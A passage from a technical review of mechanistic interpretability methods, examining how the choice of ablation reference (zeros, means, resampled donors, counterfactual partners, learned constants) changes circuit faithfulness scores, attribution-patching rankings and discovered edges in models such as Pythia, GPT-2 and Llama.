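Makou and colleagues suspected that their partner inputs created another kind of false result. In the task they studied, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should predict the target next. The partner input replaces the repeated five words with new random ones, so the context no longer indicates that the target comes next.

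One study tested whether models use different circuits for rare and common words. It sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data. In four conditions, one per band, all the words in a prompt and its partner came from the same band. A fifth condition mixed the bands. The study ran ACDC, the edge-removing search algorithm, with these partners on five Pythia models. ACDC selected somewhat different edges for each condition.

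To find out whether the differences mattered, they took the following steps:

1. They kept only the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions.
2. They added the edges that it had selected in just one condition, such as the band of rare words.
3. They measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four.

With resampling, the added edges helped more on their own condition. The advantage was only two or three percentage points, but it was statistically significant in all five models. Taken at face value, this result means the models have a few connections that specialise in words of a certain frequency.

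Makou and colleagues then repeated the test with zeros and with the mean over the partner prompts at each position. The table, calculated from their reported gains, shows the advantage on the edges' own condition as a share of all answers.

| Model | Resampling | Zeros | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.068 |
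| Pythia-1B | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

The advantage almost vanished under zero ablation and wasn't statistically significant under mean ablation. Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. In the three largest models, zero ablation reduced accuracy to 2% or less whichever edges were added, so an advantage of two or three points could hardly have appeared. The best evidence comes from Pythia-160M, where the added edges still raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, both on their own condition and on the others. The results with mean ablation suggest the opposite. In the three largest models, the advantage was two to four times as large as with resampling, and it missed significance only because the results varied more.

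The three methods also remove different information. The prompt and its partner are identical up to the repeated words, and a transformer's activations don't depend on later tokens, so every activation at the first 16 positions is the same in both. Resampling changes nothing there, so the circuit still receives the original words and the target. Zero and mean ablation overwrite those positions too. A circuit found with resampling could leave out the edges that process them, which may be why the shared edges alone scored at most 0.5% with mean ablation in the three largest models.

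Makou and colleagues didn't trace the advantage to particular donors. The advantage may come from donors and prompts sharing a frequency band. For example, ACDC may keep some edges because they limit the disruption from rare-word donors, and those edges would help most when the test also uses rare-word donors. An experimenter could check this by testing rare-word prompts with common-word donors. If the advantage depended on the donors and not the prompts, it would be an artifact.

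Their broader finding doesn't depend on the answer. With resample ablation, the added edges gave the other conditions 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave their own, and with mean ablation 66% to 96%. Most of what these edges do is therefore useful for words of any frequency. It is still unclear whether they are also slightly specialised. In their replication on subject-verb agreement, Makou and colleagues caution that an effect being significant under one ablation but not another doesn't prove that the two ablations disagree.

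### Checking a set of donors

Most of these problems are visible in the donors before anyone runs the model:

- Row order. Print a few dozen prompts next to their donors and count how many share a sentence. Datasets often store variants of a prompt together, so "the next row" is rarely a random choice. Shuffling the rows breaks this pattern, but it doesn't stop donors from having the wrong labels.
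- Label overlap. Count how often each label set in the prompts is paired with each label set in the donors. If the experiment takes the labels as given, every donor should use the same label set as its prompt. The same applies to the prompts that go into a mean.
- Class balance. Calculate the share $q$ of donors whose correct answer is the same as the prompt's. For a task with two answers, the average dose is about $2q - 1$, so a neutral ablation needs a $q$ of 0.5 and a partner with the opposite answer needs a $q$ of 0. With 100 randomly drawn donors, chance alone moves the average dose by about 0.1.
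- Length. Compare the prompts in tokens and not in words, using the tokenizer of each model. One of Gao and Gao's labels, "zorp", takes more than one token in at least one of their three models. A donor with an extra token shifts everything after it, so patching by position would copy activations from the wrong words.

Two further checks require running the model. First, the model should perform the task well on both the prompts and their partners, since otherwise a partner's activations may not represent the alternative answer. Second, a partner that changes the wording but not the answer, like Gao and Gao's sentence of the same class, should leave the score almost unchanged. If it doesn't, the main comparison is probably also measuring something other than the detail under study.

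## How faithfulness scores move when the reference changes

The cleanest way to measure how much a faithfulness score depends on the reference is to keep the circuit fixed and change only the reference inputs. Most experiments also change another part of the method, such as whether they ablate heads or connections, which can affect the score as much as the reference does.

### The zero point of a normalised score

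The raw share of the logit difference that survives ablation treats a logit difference of 0 as complete failure. A normalised score uses the empty circuit as its zero point instead. Write $m(M)$ for the whole model's value on the metric, $m(C)$ for the value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and $m(\text{empty})$ for the value when everything is ablated. The score is then

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{empty})}{m(M) - m(\text{empty})}$$

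A circuit gets a faithfulness score of 1 if it matches the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit. The empty circuit's output comes entirely from replacement values, so the zero point depends on the reference.

Suppose $m(M) = 4$ and $m(C) = 3$. If the replacement values favour neither answer, $m(\text{empty})$ is 0 and the score is 3/4, or 0.75. If the values instead come from counterfactual partners with the opposite answer, replacing every activation gives the model's output on the partner, so $m(\text{empty})$ is −4 and the score is 7/8, or 0.875. The score is higher even though the circuit separates the two answers by the same amount.

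The general relation is easiest to see with the raw share $s = m(C)/m(M)$ and the ratio $e = m(\text{empty})/m(M)$:

$$1 - F = \frac{1 - s}{1 - e}$$

With opposite partners, $e$ is −1, so normalising halves the circuit's shortfall. A circuit with no preference between the answers has a raw share of 0 but a normalised score of 0.5.

The method in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains a small set of extra weights so that a behaviour runs through fewer edges, and fills each removed edge with the value from a counterfactual partner. One circuit, for subject-verb agreement in Gemma-3-4B, has a normalised score of 0.65 but picks the right verb on only 55.5% of prompts. If the partners are exact opposites, that score corresponds to a raw share of only 0.30. The original model is itself right only about 63% of the time.

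In practice, $m(C)$ usually changes with the reference too, because replacement values with a wrong answer pull the circuit's output down. Suppose the circuit adds $c$ to the logit difference, the rest of the model adds $r$, and all the replacement values have dose $\lambda$. If the contributions simply add up, then

$$F = \frac{(c + \lambda r) - \lambda(c + r)}{(c + r) - \lambda(c + r)} = \frac{c}{c + r}$$

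The dose cancels, as long as it isn't exactly +1. The table shows this for $c = 3$ and $r = 1$.

| Replacement values | Dose | $m(C)$ | $m(\text{empty})$ | Raw share | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner with the opposite answer | −1 | 2 | −4 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Mean over a balanced set | 0 | 3 | 0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Mean with 80% of references from the prompt's class | +0.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 90% | 0.75 |

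Two studies could therefore report raw shares of 50% and 90% for the same circuit just because their replacement values have different doses. In an additive model, changing the dose alone doesn't change the normalised score. If the normalised scores also differ, either the contributions aren't additive or the studies differ in something besides the dose.

### What an empty circuit scores

Accuracy has the same problem, because an empty circuit may not perform at chance. Senthil Kumar measured the accuracy of eight models on four tasks with every edge carrying the partner's value. The table shows the ranges across models.

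| Task | Guessing | Empty circuit | Circuit intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.50 | 0.485–0.555 | 0.965–1.000 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.50 | 0.150–0.375 | 0.695–0.850 |
| Copying the second word of a repeated pair | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.925–1.000 |
| Python docstrings | 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.415–1.000 |

The partners explain most of the pattern. For IOI, Senthil Kumar builds the partner by replacing the second "John" with a third name. John and Mary then appear once each, so the partner does not strongly favor either name, and the empty circuit performs at about chance.

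In the agreement task, the partner's correct verb is the prompt's wrong verb. The empty circuit should therefore be right only when the model would have got the partner wrong. The results fit this. In GPT-2, the empty circuit is right on 17% of prompts and the original model is wrong on 19%. In Gemma-3-4B, the figures are 37.5% and 37%.

An accuracy of 50% therefore means different things on different tasks. An IOI circuit with this accuracy does no better than an empty one, while an agreement circuit with it has offset at least part of the partner's bias towards the wrong verb.

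### Re-scoring the IOI circuit

The published IOI circuit's original score of 87% came from ablating heads with ABC means at the token positions given in the circuit's description. Miller and colleagues re-scored the circuit with every combination of heads or edges, means or single ABC donors, and those positions or all positions. They also varied the prompts and the way of averaging. All of these scores are raw shares.

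| Change | Does it change the replacement values? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| ABC means to single ABC donors | Yes | Lower, but significantly so only for heads |
| Ablating heads to ablating edges | No | Much higher |
| The circuit's positions to all positions | No | Lower |
| Dividing after averaging to dividing before averaging | No | Much higher |
| Subject named second to subject named first | No, apart from the matching template | Higher |

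Only the first row is mainly about the reference. Both versions use ABC prompts, so the change is from an average to a single draw. The scores fell in both cases, but the drop was statistically significant only for head ablation (p = 0.00001).

Edge ablation may still be sensitive to the choice of reference. The significance test compares averages, and a few prompts have such extreme scores that they could hide a real difference. The result for heads agrees with the drop that *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found for the same circuit.

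Normalising probably wouldn't close the gap. ABC donors contain neither John nor Mary, so they shouldn't favour either name on average, and an empty circuit should have a logit difference near 0 under both mean and resample ablation. The gap more likely arises because later components respond nonlinearly to a donor's values.

#### Heads or edges

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but tested it by ablating heads. A head that stays in the circuit keeps all its connections to other circuit heads, including some the description leaves out. For example, the test kept the direct connections from Previous Token Heads to Name Mover Heads. Edge ablation also removes the connections missing from the description, so it tests the circuit as described.

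The median score with ABC means at the circuit's own positions was well over 100%, and the average was close to 150%, although a stricter test might be expected to give a lower score. On these prompts, the isolated circuit typically separates the two names more strongly than the whole model does. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this version of the test most closely matches the original hypothesis.

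As with other scores above 100%, some of the removed connections probably work against the right answer. Senthil Kumar explains normalised scores above 1 the same way. A score of 150% is not evidence of a better circuit than a score of 100%, because it means the model does something the circuit leaves out.

In another experiment, from Makou and colleagues' sequence-copying study, keeping fewer edges lowered accuracy instead. They took the edges that ACDC had selected in all five frequency conditions and used resampled partners as the reference throughout. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model, when they kept only those edges, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

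The two results are compatible. Extra connections can carry information that the circuit needs, signals that oppose the right answer, or both. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so it can't show the kind of overshoot found for IOI. We can't learn the effect of the reference by comparing a score for heads with a score for edges, even if the two experiments also used different references.

#### Averaging before or after dividing

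Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the whole model's. An experimenter could instead calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has a logit difference of 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%, while dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

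With $d_M$ and $d_C$ again as the model's and the circuit's logit differences on a prompt, and $r = d_C/d_M$, the relation between the two methods is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M]} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, d_M)}{\mathbb{E}[d_M]}$$

Averaging before dividing gives more weight to prompts where the model separates the names strongly. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first, so the circuit must tend to recover a larger share of the model's preference on prompts where that preference is weak.

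Dividing first also makes the average sensitive to outliers. If the model separates the names by 0.01 and the circuit separates them by 1, that prompt scores 10,000%. Some IOI prompts did score in the tens of thousands of percent.

#### Spread between prompts

Scores vary widely between prompts even without these outliers, with the middle half covering a range of up to 50 percentage points. These scores come from mean ablation, so the random choice of donor can't be the cause. The order of the names explains some of the variation. Prompts that name the subject first, such as the running example with John and Mary, scored consistently higher than prompts that name it second.

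Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit's scores should have a low spread as well as a high average, because very high and very low scores may cancel out in the average. Changing the reference could change this spread without changing the average, so they recommend reporting the worst case too.

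### Docstrings

The docstring circuit is part of a small, four-layer attention-only model. The model's input is a Python function followed by documentation that describes the function's arguments in order, and its task is to predict the name of the next argument. If the function's last four arguments are `file`, `run`, `client` and `project`, and the documentation has described `file` and `run`, the right answer is `client`.

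Heimersheim and Janiak, who found the circuit, tested it by resampling heads at all token positions and counting how often the right argument had the highest logit. This happened on 58% of prompts for the circuit and 56% for the whole model, so the circuit looked complete by this measure.

Miller and colleagues found that the result depended on several choices:

- With edge ablation, means gave a much higher score than resampling. They write that edge resampling would have made the original researchers trust the circuit less, and edge means might have made them trust it more.
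- Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its description greatly lowered the score, for heads as well as edges. This suggests that the circuit does important work at other positions.
- The probability of the right answer varied widely between prompts.

Token positions had the opposite effect for IOI, where a test that followed the circuit's description gave higher scores than one that treated all positions alike. So no general correction would make scores from the two kinds of test comparable.

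The metric may explain why the choice between means and donors matters so much for docstring edges. The donor functions have entirely different argument names, and the list of wrong answers for these prompts appears to include those names. A resampled edge can therefore promote a name that competes with the right answer, while a mean over many functions spreads this effect across many names. The IOI metric leaves out the donors' names, so they can't compete with the right answer there.

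### Sports players

The third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls a famous player's sport. The prompt gives one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then names another player, such as the football player Phil Simms, whose sport the model must supply. The metric is how often the model ranks the right sport above the two alternatives.

Each donor prompt names a player of a different sport, so accuracy is 0% when donors replace everything. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit also falls to 0% under resampling, which by this metric is no better than an empty circuit. It does much better under mean ablation.

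A circuit can contribute to the correct answer even when accuracy is 0%. Suppose the donor's values favour baseball over football by 5 logits, and the circuit adds 3 for football. The model still answers "baseball" every time, so accuracy is 0 with or without the circuit. A normalised logit difference would include the circuit's 3 logits. Accuracy is least informative when the donors strongly favour one wrong answer, as they do here.

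Miller and colleagues also caution that the researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to locate the part of the model that recalls the fact, not everything the task needs, so a failure of sufficiency doesn't refute their claim. A test of necessity is more relevant, and the circuit passes it with both references, since ablating the circuit itself destroys performance whether the replacement values come from means or from donors.

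### Cases where means do more damage than donors

Each of the three published circuits scored lower with donors than with means in at least one comparison. The copying circuits from the frequency study scored higher with donors. With resampled partners, their average accuracy on the condition used to find them was 0.42 in the smallest Pythia model and between 0.88 and 0.96 in the others. Makou and colleagues report accuracies between 0.14 and 0.68 with means over the partner prompts at each position.

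This is probably because resampling leaves the first 16 positions of these prompts unchanged, while mean ablation overwrites them and removes information that the circuit had been receiving without having to compute it. Resampling is therefore not always the stricter test, since a closely matched donor can preserve much more information than a mean does, even when both come from the same set of prompts.

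Senthil Kumar found a larger drop on docstrings, using circuits built with partner values. The table shows three of these circuits under mean ablation. The last column gives each circuit's size as a share of the model's edges.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Accuracy with means | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 0.00 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 0.00 | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.92 | 5.7% |

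The test compares the right argument with three others from the same function, so a circuit that had only lost the relevant information should get about a quarter of the prompts right. An accuracy of 0.00 means that the circuit consistently ranks a wrong argument above the right one. The mean activations might, for instance, make it always select the argument at another position. *Circuit Condensation* doesn't specify which inputs were used to compute them, so the cause is hard to identify.

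The extra training may explain this sensitivity, because the weights had adapted to partner values in the gaps. But circuits from the original models that left out a comparable share of the edges were similarly sensitive, so training can't be the full explanation. Senthil Kumar suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of ablated edges. The table is consistent with this, since the circuit that survives the change of reference keeps the largest share of its model. But three circuits are too few to establish a trend, and the models differ in other ways.

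This kind of sensitivity doesn't invalidate comparisons of circuit size within the study, because every method used partner values, but it does limit what the sizes mean. The same 64-edge circuit can be enough when the other edges carry values from a matched prompt and useless when they carry an average.

### Conclusions that survive a change of reference

Tests of necessity seem to be less sensitive. Li and Subramani compared zero ablation with means over altered task prompts for five models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. They ablated the circuit itself and left everything else intact. For each circuit they calculated two quantities:

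- Necessity is the extra loss of accuracy from removing the circuit instead of a matched random set, divided by the intact model's accuracy.
- The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is.

They selected circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate every unit's importance without ablating each one. The table shows averages over models and tasks.

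| Circuit | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Both main conclusions hold with either reference. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks matter for their task but matter about as much for other tasks, while circuits of neurons are much more specific. The drops in accuracy from individual ablations also correlate strongly between the two references, at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks and at least 0.80 for neurons.

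Some individual results change more than the averages do. For EAP-IG neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, the specificity gap rises from 19.9 points with zeros to 32.2 with means. For RelP neurons in the instruction-tuned version of that model, necessity falls from 0.49 to 0.36. The conclusions still hold because the difference between the two kinds of circuit is larger than these changes. A claim that one model's neuron circuits are ten points more specific than another's would be much less secure.

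The experiment's design probably contributes to this stability. The random set receives the same kind of replacement values as the circuit, so subtracting its effect removes some of the general disruption caused by zeros. The experiment also replaces only a small part of the model, because each circuit contains at most about the top-ranked tenth of the units. A faithfulness test on the same circuit would replace the other nine tenths.

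For this reason, we can't assume that the agreement between zeros and means here extends to faithfulness scores. The comparison also includes only means as an alternative to zeros, not resampling from each prompt's partner, which Li and Subramani mention as another option.

### Comparing two ablations directly

The agreement experiment by Makou and colleagues shows why a common robustness check can mislead. The check is to repeat a significance test with another ablation and see whether the result is still significant.

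One study tested whether circuits found with nouns of a certain frequency work better on nouns of that frequency. Each prompt has a second noun, nearer to the verb, that differs from the subject in number (singular or plural), as in "The curtains near the scaffold". The researchers built circuits for three frequency bands, using nouns of matched length, and repeated the search on three independent draws of the data. For each circuit, they subtracted its average accuracy on the other two bands from its accuracy on its own band.

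With resampled partners, the advantage was between 0.2 and 1.9 percentage points. Only the 1.9-point advantage, in Pythia-410M, was statistically significant. The significance test compared it with the advantage under every possible reassignment of the three band labels within each draw, which gives $6^3 = 216$ arrangements. The observed labels gave the largest advantage, for a p-value of 1/216, or about 0.005. Correcting for five models raises this to 0.023, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

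They then repeated the test with zeros and with means. The advantage in Pythia-410M fell to 0.2 points with zeros and roughly 0 with means, and no model had a significant advantage under either method. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the original advantage was an artifact of resampling.

A significant result and a non-significant one needn't differ significantly from each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method gives an advantage of 1.9 points with a standard error of 0.7, and another gives 0.2 points with a standard error of 1.2. Only the first is clearly above zero. But if the errors are independent, the difference between the two is 1.7 points with a standard error of about 1.4, and chance could easily produce a difference that large.

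Makou and colleagues therefore tested the differences between methods directly. For Pythia-410M, the results were:

| Comparison | p-value | After correction for five models |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling minus zeros | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Resampling minus means | 0.037 | 0.093 |

Neither difference remains significant after correction, and the same is true of the other models. The data are consistent with either an artifact of resampling or a small real advantage that the other two methods failed to detect.

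Such a failure is plausible, because the circuits barely worked under zero ablation. They kept about 90% or more of the whole model's accuracy on average with resampled partners, but with zeros they chose the right verb on only 33% to 51% of prompts, when guessing would give 50%. The lowest scores may occur because a circuit without the subject's grammatical number matches the verb to the nearer noun, which always has the wrong number. With means, adding a band's own edges to the edges shared by all bands raised accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, which left almost no room for an advantage on one band over another.

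## How attribution rankings and discovered edges move

The comparisons so far have mostly started from a finished circuit. To find a circuit, researchers usually rank every component or edge by the effect of ablating it and keep the highest-ranked ones. Each effect depends on the replacement value, so changing the reference inputs can change the resulting circuit.

### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

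Measuring every effect directly takes at least one run of the model per edge, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges by Li and Janson's count. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs. Let $a$ be an activation's value on the prompt, $r$ its reference value, and $f$ the metric as a function of this one activation. Over a short distance, a smooth function changes by about its slope times the distance:

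$$f(r) - f(a) \approx f'(a)\,(r - a)$$

The left side is the exact effect of the ablation. If the activation is a vector, the gradient replaces the slope and the product becomes a dot product. Running the model once on the prompt and once on the reference input gives $a$ and $r$ for every activation, and a single backward pass then gives all the gradients.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, EAP takes the difference in $u$'s output and the gradient at $v$'s input. They averaged each edge's absolute score over many prompts and their partners, then kept the $k$ edges with the highest averages. The gradient comes from the clean prompt alone, so the reference affects the ranking only through the difference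 $r - a$.

The estimates can be poor. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that they correlated fairly weakly with exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), which were about half the size of the estimates on average. For the worst outliers, the metric's curve flattened on the way to the partner's value, so the slope at the start overstated the effect. EAP still recovered the circuits from earlier studies better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

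The reference also affects how accurate the estimate is. The largest term that the approximation leaves out is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f''(a)\,(r - a)^2$$

so a reference value three times as far from the clean one gives roughly nine times the error. Zero will often be the distant one for a component that is highly active on the task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, and it describes another method, Guided-AP, that measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors it finds there to correct the remaining estimates.

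### A ranking that flips

Suppose component A has an activation of 3 on the prompt and a gradient of 0.5, while component B has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1. Subtracting the reference value from the clean value and multiplying the result by the gradient gives the estimated drop in the logit difference, which the table shows for invented reference values.

| Reference | A's value | B's value | Drop from A | Drop from B | Ranked first |
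|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | A |
| General-text mean | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 | A |
| Task mean | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | B |
| Counterfactual partner | 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | B |

A is nearly inactive on ordinary text but averages 2 on task prompts, so most of its output is shared across the task prompts. Replacing A's output with zero or its general-text mean removes that shared part, while replacing it with the task mean keeps it. B contributes more than A to distinguishing the prompt from its partner, but ablating B to its general-text mean shows almost no effect because that mean is close to B's value on this prompt.

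The last two references give the same order because each task mean lies halfway between the clean value and the partner's value, at a dose of 0. Using the partner instead of the mean therefore doubles every drop, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If a mean and a partner rank components differently under EAP, some of the means must lie away from the midpoint.

A real ranking averages over many prompts. Write $G(x)$ for the gradient on prompt $x$ and $\mu$ for the average activation over the prompts. For any fixed reference value $r$, the average signed score is

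$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(x)\,(a(x) - r)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}(G, a) + \mathbb{E}[G]\,(\mu - r)$$

The covariance doesn't depend on the reference, so scores computed with zero, a general-text mean and a task mean can differ only in the second term, the average gradient times the difference between the component's average output and the reference. A component that outputs 5 on every task prompt can get a large score when the reference is zero, but its score is exactly 0 when the reference is the task mean.

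With the task mean, a component's score is nonzero only if its gradient varies with its activation across prompts. This happens in IOI because the right answer is "Mary" on some prompts and "John" on others. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Syed and colleagues did, stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, but then the formula no longer holds exactly.

### Averaging gradients along a path

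The gradient on the clean prompt is sometimes useless for ranking edges. KL divergence from the original output, a common metric in circuit searches, is 0 when nothing is ablated. This is its minimum, so its gradient there is also 0, and EAP would give every edge a score of 0.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) solves this with EAP-IG, a method that uses integrated gradients. It blends the input embeddings of the prompt and its partner in several proportions, averages the gradients computed at these blends, and multiplies the average by the same activation difference as before. In practice, five blends were enough.

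In EAP-IG, the reference changes the average gradient as well as the distance. Suppose the metric rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and is flat after that. The clean value is 2 and the reference value is 0. The slope at the clean value is 0, so EAP predicts no effect, although the metric falls by 1. EAP-IG uses the average slope along the path from 2 to 0. Half of the path has a slope of 1 and half has a slope of 0, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct drop of 1. If the reference value were 1.5 instead, the whole path would be flat and the average slope would be 0.

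EAP-IG has two versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends only the inputs and lets the model compute everything else, while EAP-IG-activations blends each layer's activations separately. A mean activation doesn't belong to any one input, so EAP-IG-inputs has no second prompt to blend with when the reference is a mean. The natural workaround is to blend with a partner prompt and use the mean only in the activation difference.

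### How much edge scores vary between prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on many IOI prompts and their partners. The effect of a single edge typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

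Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise, as it does for donors. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes 25 pairs if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 100 if it equals the mean. Even with a 10% error, two edges with similar true effects can easily swap ranks, and near the cutoff a swap can change which edge is included in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues redrew their set of prompts at random 100 times and repeated the search each time. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the index averaged 0.34 for IOI, 0.69 for subject-verb agreement, and 0.33 for Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. These figures are a baseline for judging any change of reference.

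### Changing only the reference

Méloux and colleagues also compared seven ways of running the search on the same prompts. The most striking drop they report, to an overlap of 0.086 on Greater-Than, comes from a comparison that changes both the reference and whether the search sums the scores over prompts or takes their median. Three of the seven searches differ only in the reference; all three use EAP-IG-inputs and sum the scores.

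The table compares each circuit with the median of the seven. On every task, at least one circuit is identical to that median. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the whole model's.

| Task | Reference | Edges | Overlap with the median circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Mean | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Greater-Than | Positional mean | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 |
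| Greater-Than | Partner | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| IOI | Mean | 7 | 0.182 | 0.72 |
| IOI | Positional mean | 6 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| IOI | Partner | 7 | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| Agreement | Mean | 24 | 0.960 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | Positional mean | 22 | 0.808 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | Partner | 25 | 1.000 | 0.75 |

The number of shared edges can be calculated from the overlaps and the circuit sizes. On Greater-Than, all 16 edges of the partner circuit are also in the 28-edge mean circuit, so the two searches differ mainly in how many edges they keep. The positional-mean circuit shares only 14 edges with the mean circuit. On the agreement task, the partner circuit contains every edge of the mean circuit and one more. On IOI, the mean and partner circuits each share two edges with the positional-mean circuit, but the figures aren't enough to determine how many they share with each other.

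Averaging separately at each position changed the circuit more than replacing the mean with a partner did, at least on Greater-Than and agreement. The pattern was similar in GPT-2 Small, where the mean and the partner gave the same 20 edges for IOI and the positional mean gave 18 of those.

This is the reverse of what the midpoint argument implies, since the positional mean should be the one halfway between a prompt and an opposite partner. But the partners in Greater-Than aren't opposites. In the version of the task that Li and Janson describe, the starting year in every partner ends in "01", so the partner acts much like a fixed reference value. If the positional mean is taken over the task prompts, it sets the second term of the formula for average scores to zero, while a partner or a pooled mean leaves some of that term. That could explain why the positional mean gives a different circuit,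 but nobody has tested it.

These changes are not large compared with those from redrawing the prompts. On Greater-Than, replacing the mean with a partner gave an overlap of 0.571, while two random draws of the same data overlapped by 0.33 on average. The positional mean gave 0.298, about the same as that average. Both overlaps on agreement are above the baseline of 0.69. Only the IOI overlaps fall clearly below their baseline, but those circuits have only six or seven edges, so a single edge has a large effect on the index. Changing the kind of gradient could matter more than changing the reference. With partner values, EAP-IG-activations produced a Greater-Than circuit that overlapped the median one by only 0.098.

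These circuits are also tiny, with between 6 and 33 edges in a model far larger than GPT-2 Small. On IOI, they disagree with the whole model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The five searches that used partner values found circuits of 3 to 12 edges, some with very little in common, but all had an IOI error of 0.69. The choice of edges evidently made almost no difference to the output. If each circuit was tested with the reference that found it, the higher error with positional means probably comes from the replacement values rather than worse edges. The overlaps therefore describe how the top of a ranking moves, but they don't compare working circuits.

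Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes when the prompts are redrawn, and repeating the search with a range of counterfactuals.

### Importance measured with a learned constant

Instead of relying on a choice of reference inputs, optimal ablation learns the constant that does the least damage on the task. To see how this affects a ranking, Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 Small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks on IOI, one at a time, with six kinds of replacement value. They measured damage as the KL divergence from the original output and compared each ranking with the one from partner prompts, which change only the names in the sentence.

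| Replacement value | Rank correlation with the partner | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Random IOI donor | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Mean over partner prompts | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Learned constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Partner | 1 | 0.0296 |

Zero ablation agrees clearly less well with the partner's ranking of components than the other references do. The two means and the random donors agree with it about equally well, even though a random donor does considerably more damage than a mean. So changing the reference can change the size of an effect a lot while changing the order of the components much less. The comparison doesn't include a general-text mean.

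On average, a learned constant causes less than an eighth as much damage as the partner, but for the median component it causes 89% as much. A few components must therefore account for most of the gap.

A learned constant keeps spoofing (misleading information from the replacement value) to a minimum and doesn't need a matching partner prompt. Partner prompts work well only when they match the original token by token, which is impossible if the detail under study is an added word, such as the "not" in "Paris is not a city in the country of". *Beyond Patching* (2026) also notes that good pairs are much harder to build for natural text and multi-step tasks than for templates. In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson used one learned constant per component for all positions except the first, so the prompts didn't have to line up.

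Learned constants also make small circuits look much better. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the lowest loss Li and Janson reached was 32% lower with learned constants than with partners, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random donors. They read this as evidence that the other methods understate how much a small circuit can do. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also came closer to the best available under learned constants. The best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than theirs, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits had 84% or 85% less.

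The main objection is that a constant tuned for good performance may help the model as well as remove a component. With one vector for each head, MLP block and input embedding, the search can adjust roughly 19,000 numbers in GPT-2 Small. None of them can encode the answer to a particular prompt, but together they can put later components into an unusually favourable state.

Li and Janson accept that optimal ablation might activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task, but argue that a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task because they would waste capacity. This argument is weaker for IOI, because its circuit has backup heads. A constant that activated them would make the Name Movers look less important than they are. A low loss can't show whether the circuit is using its normal mechanisms, since either kind could produce it. One could check whether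 the heads in the circuit still attend to the same words as in a normal run.

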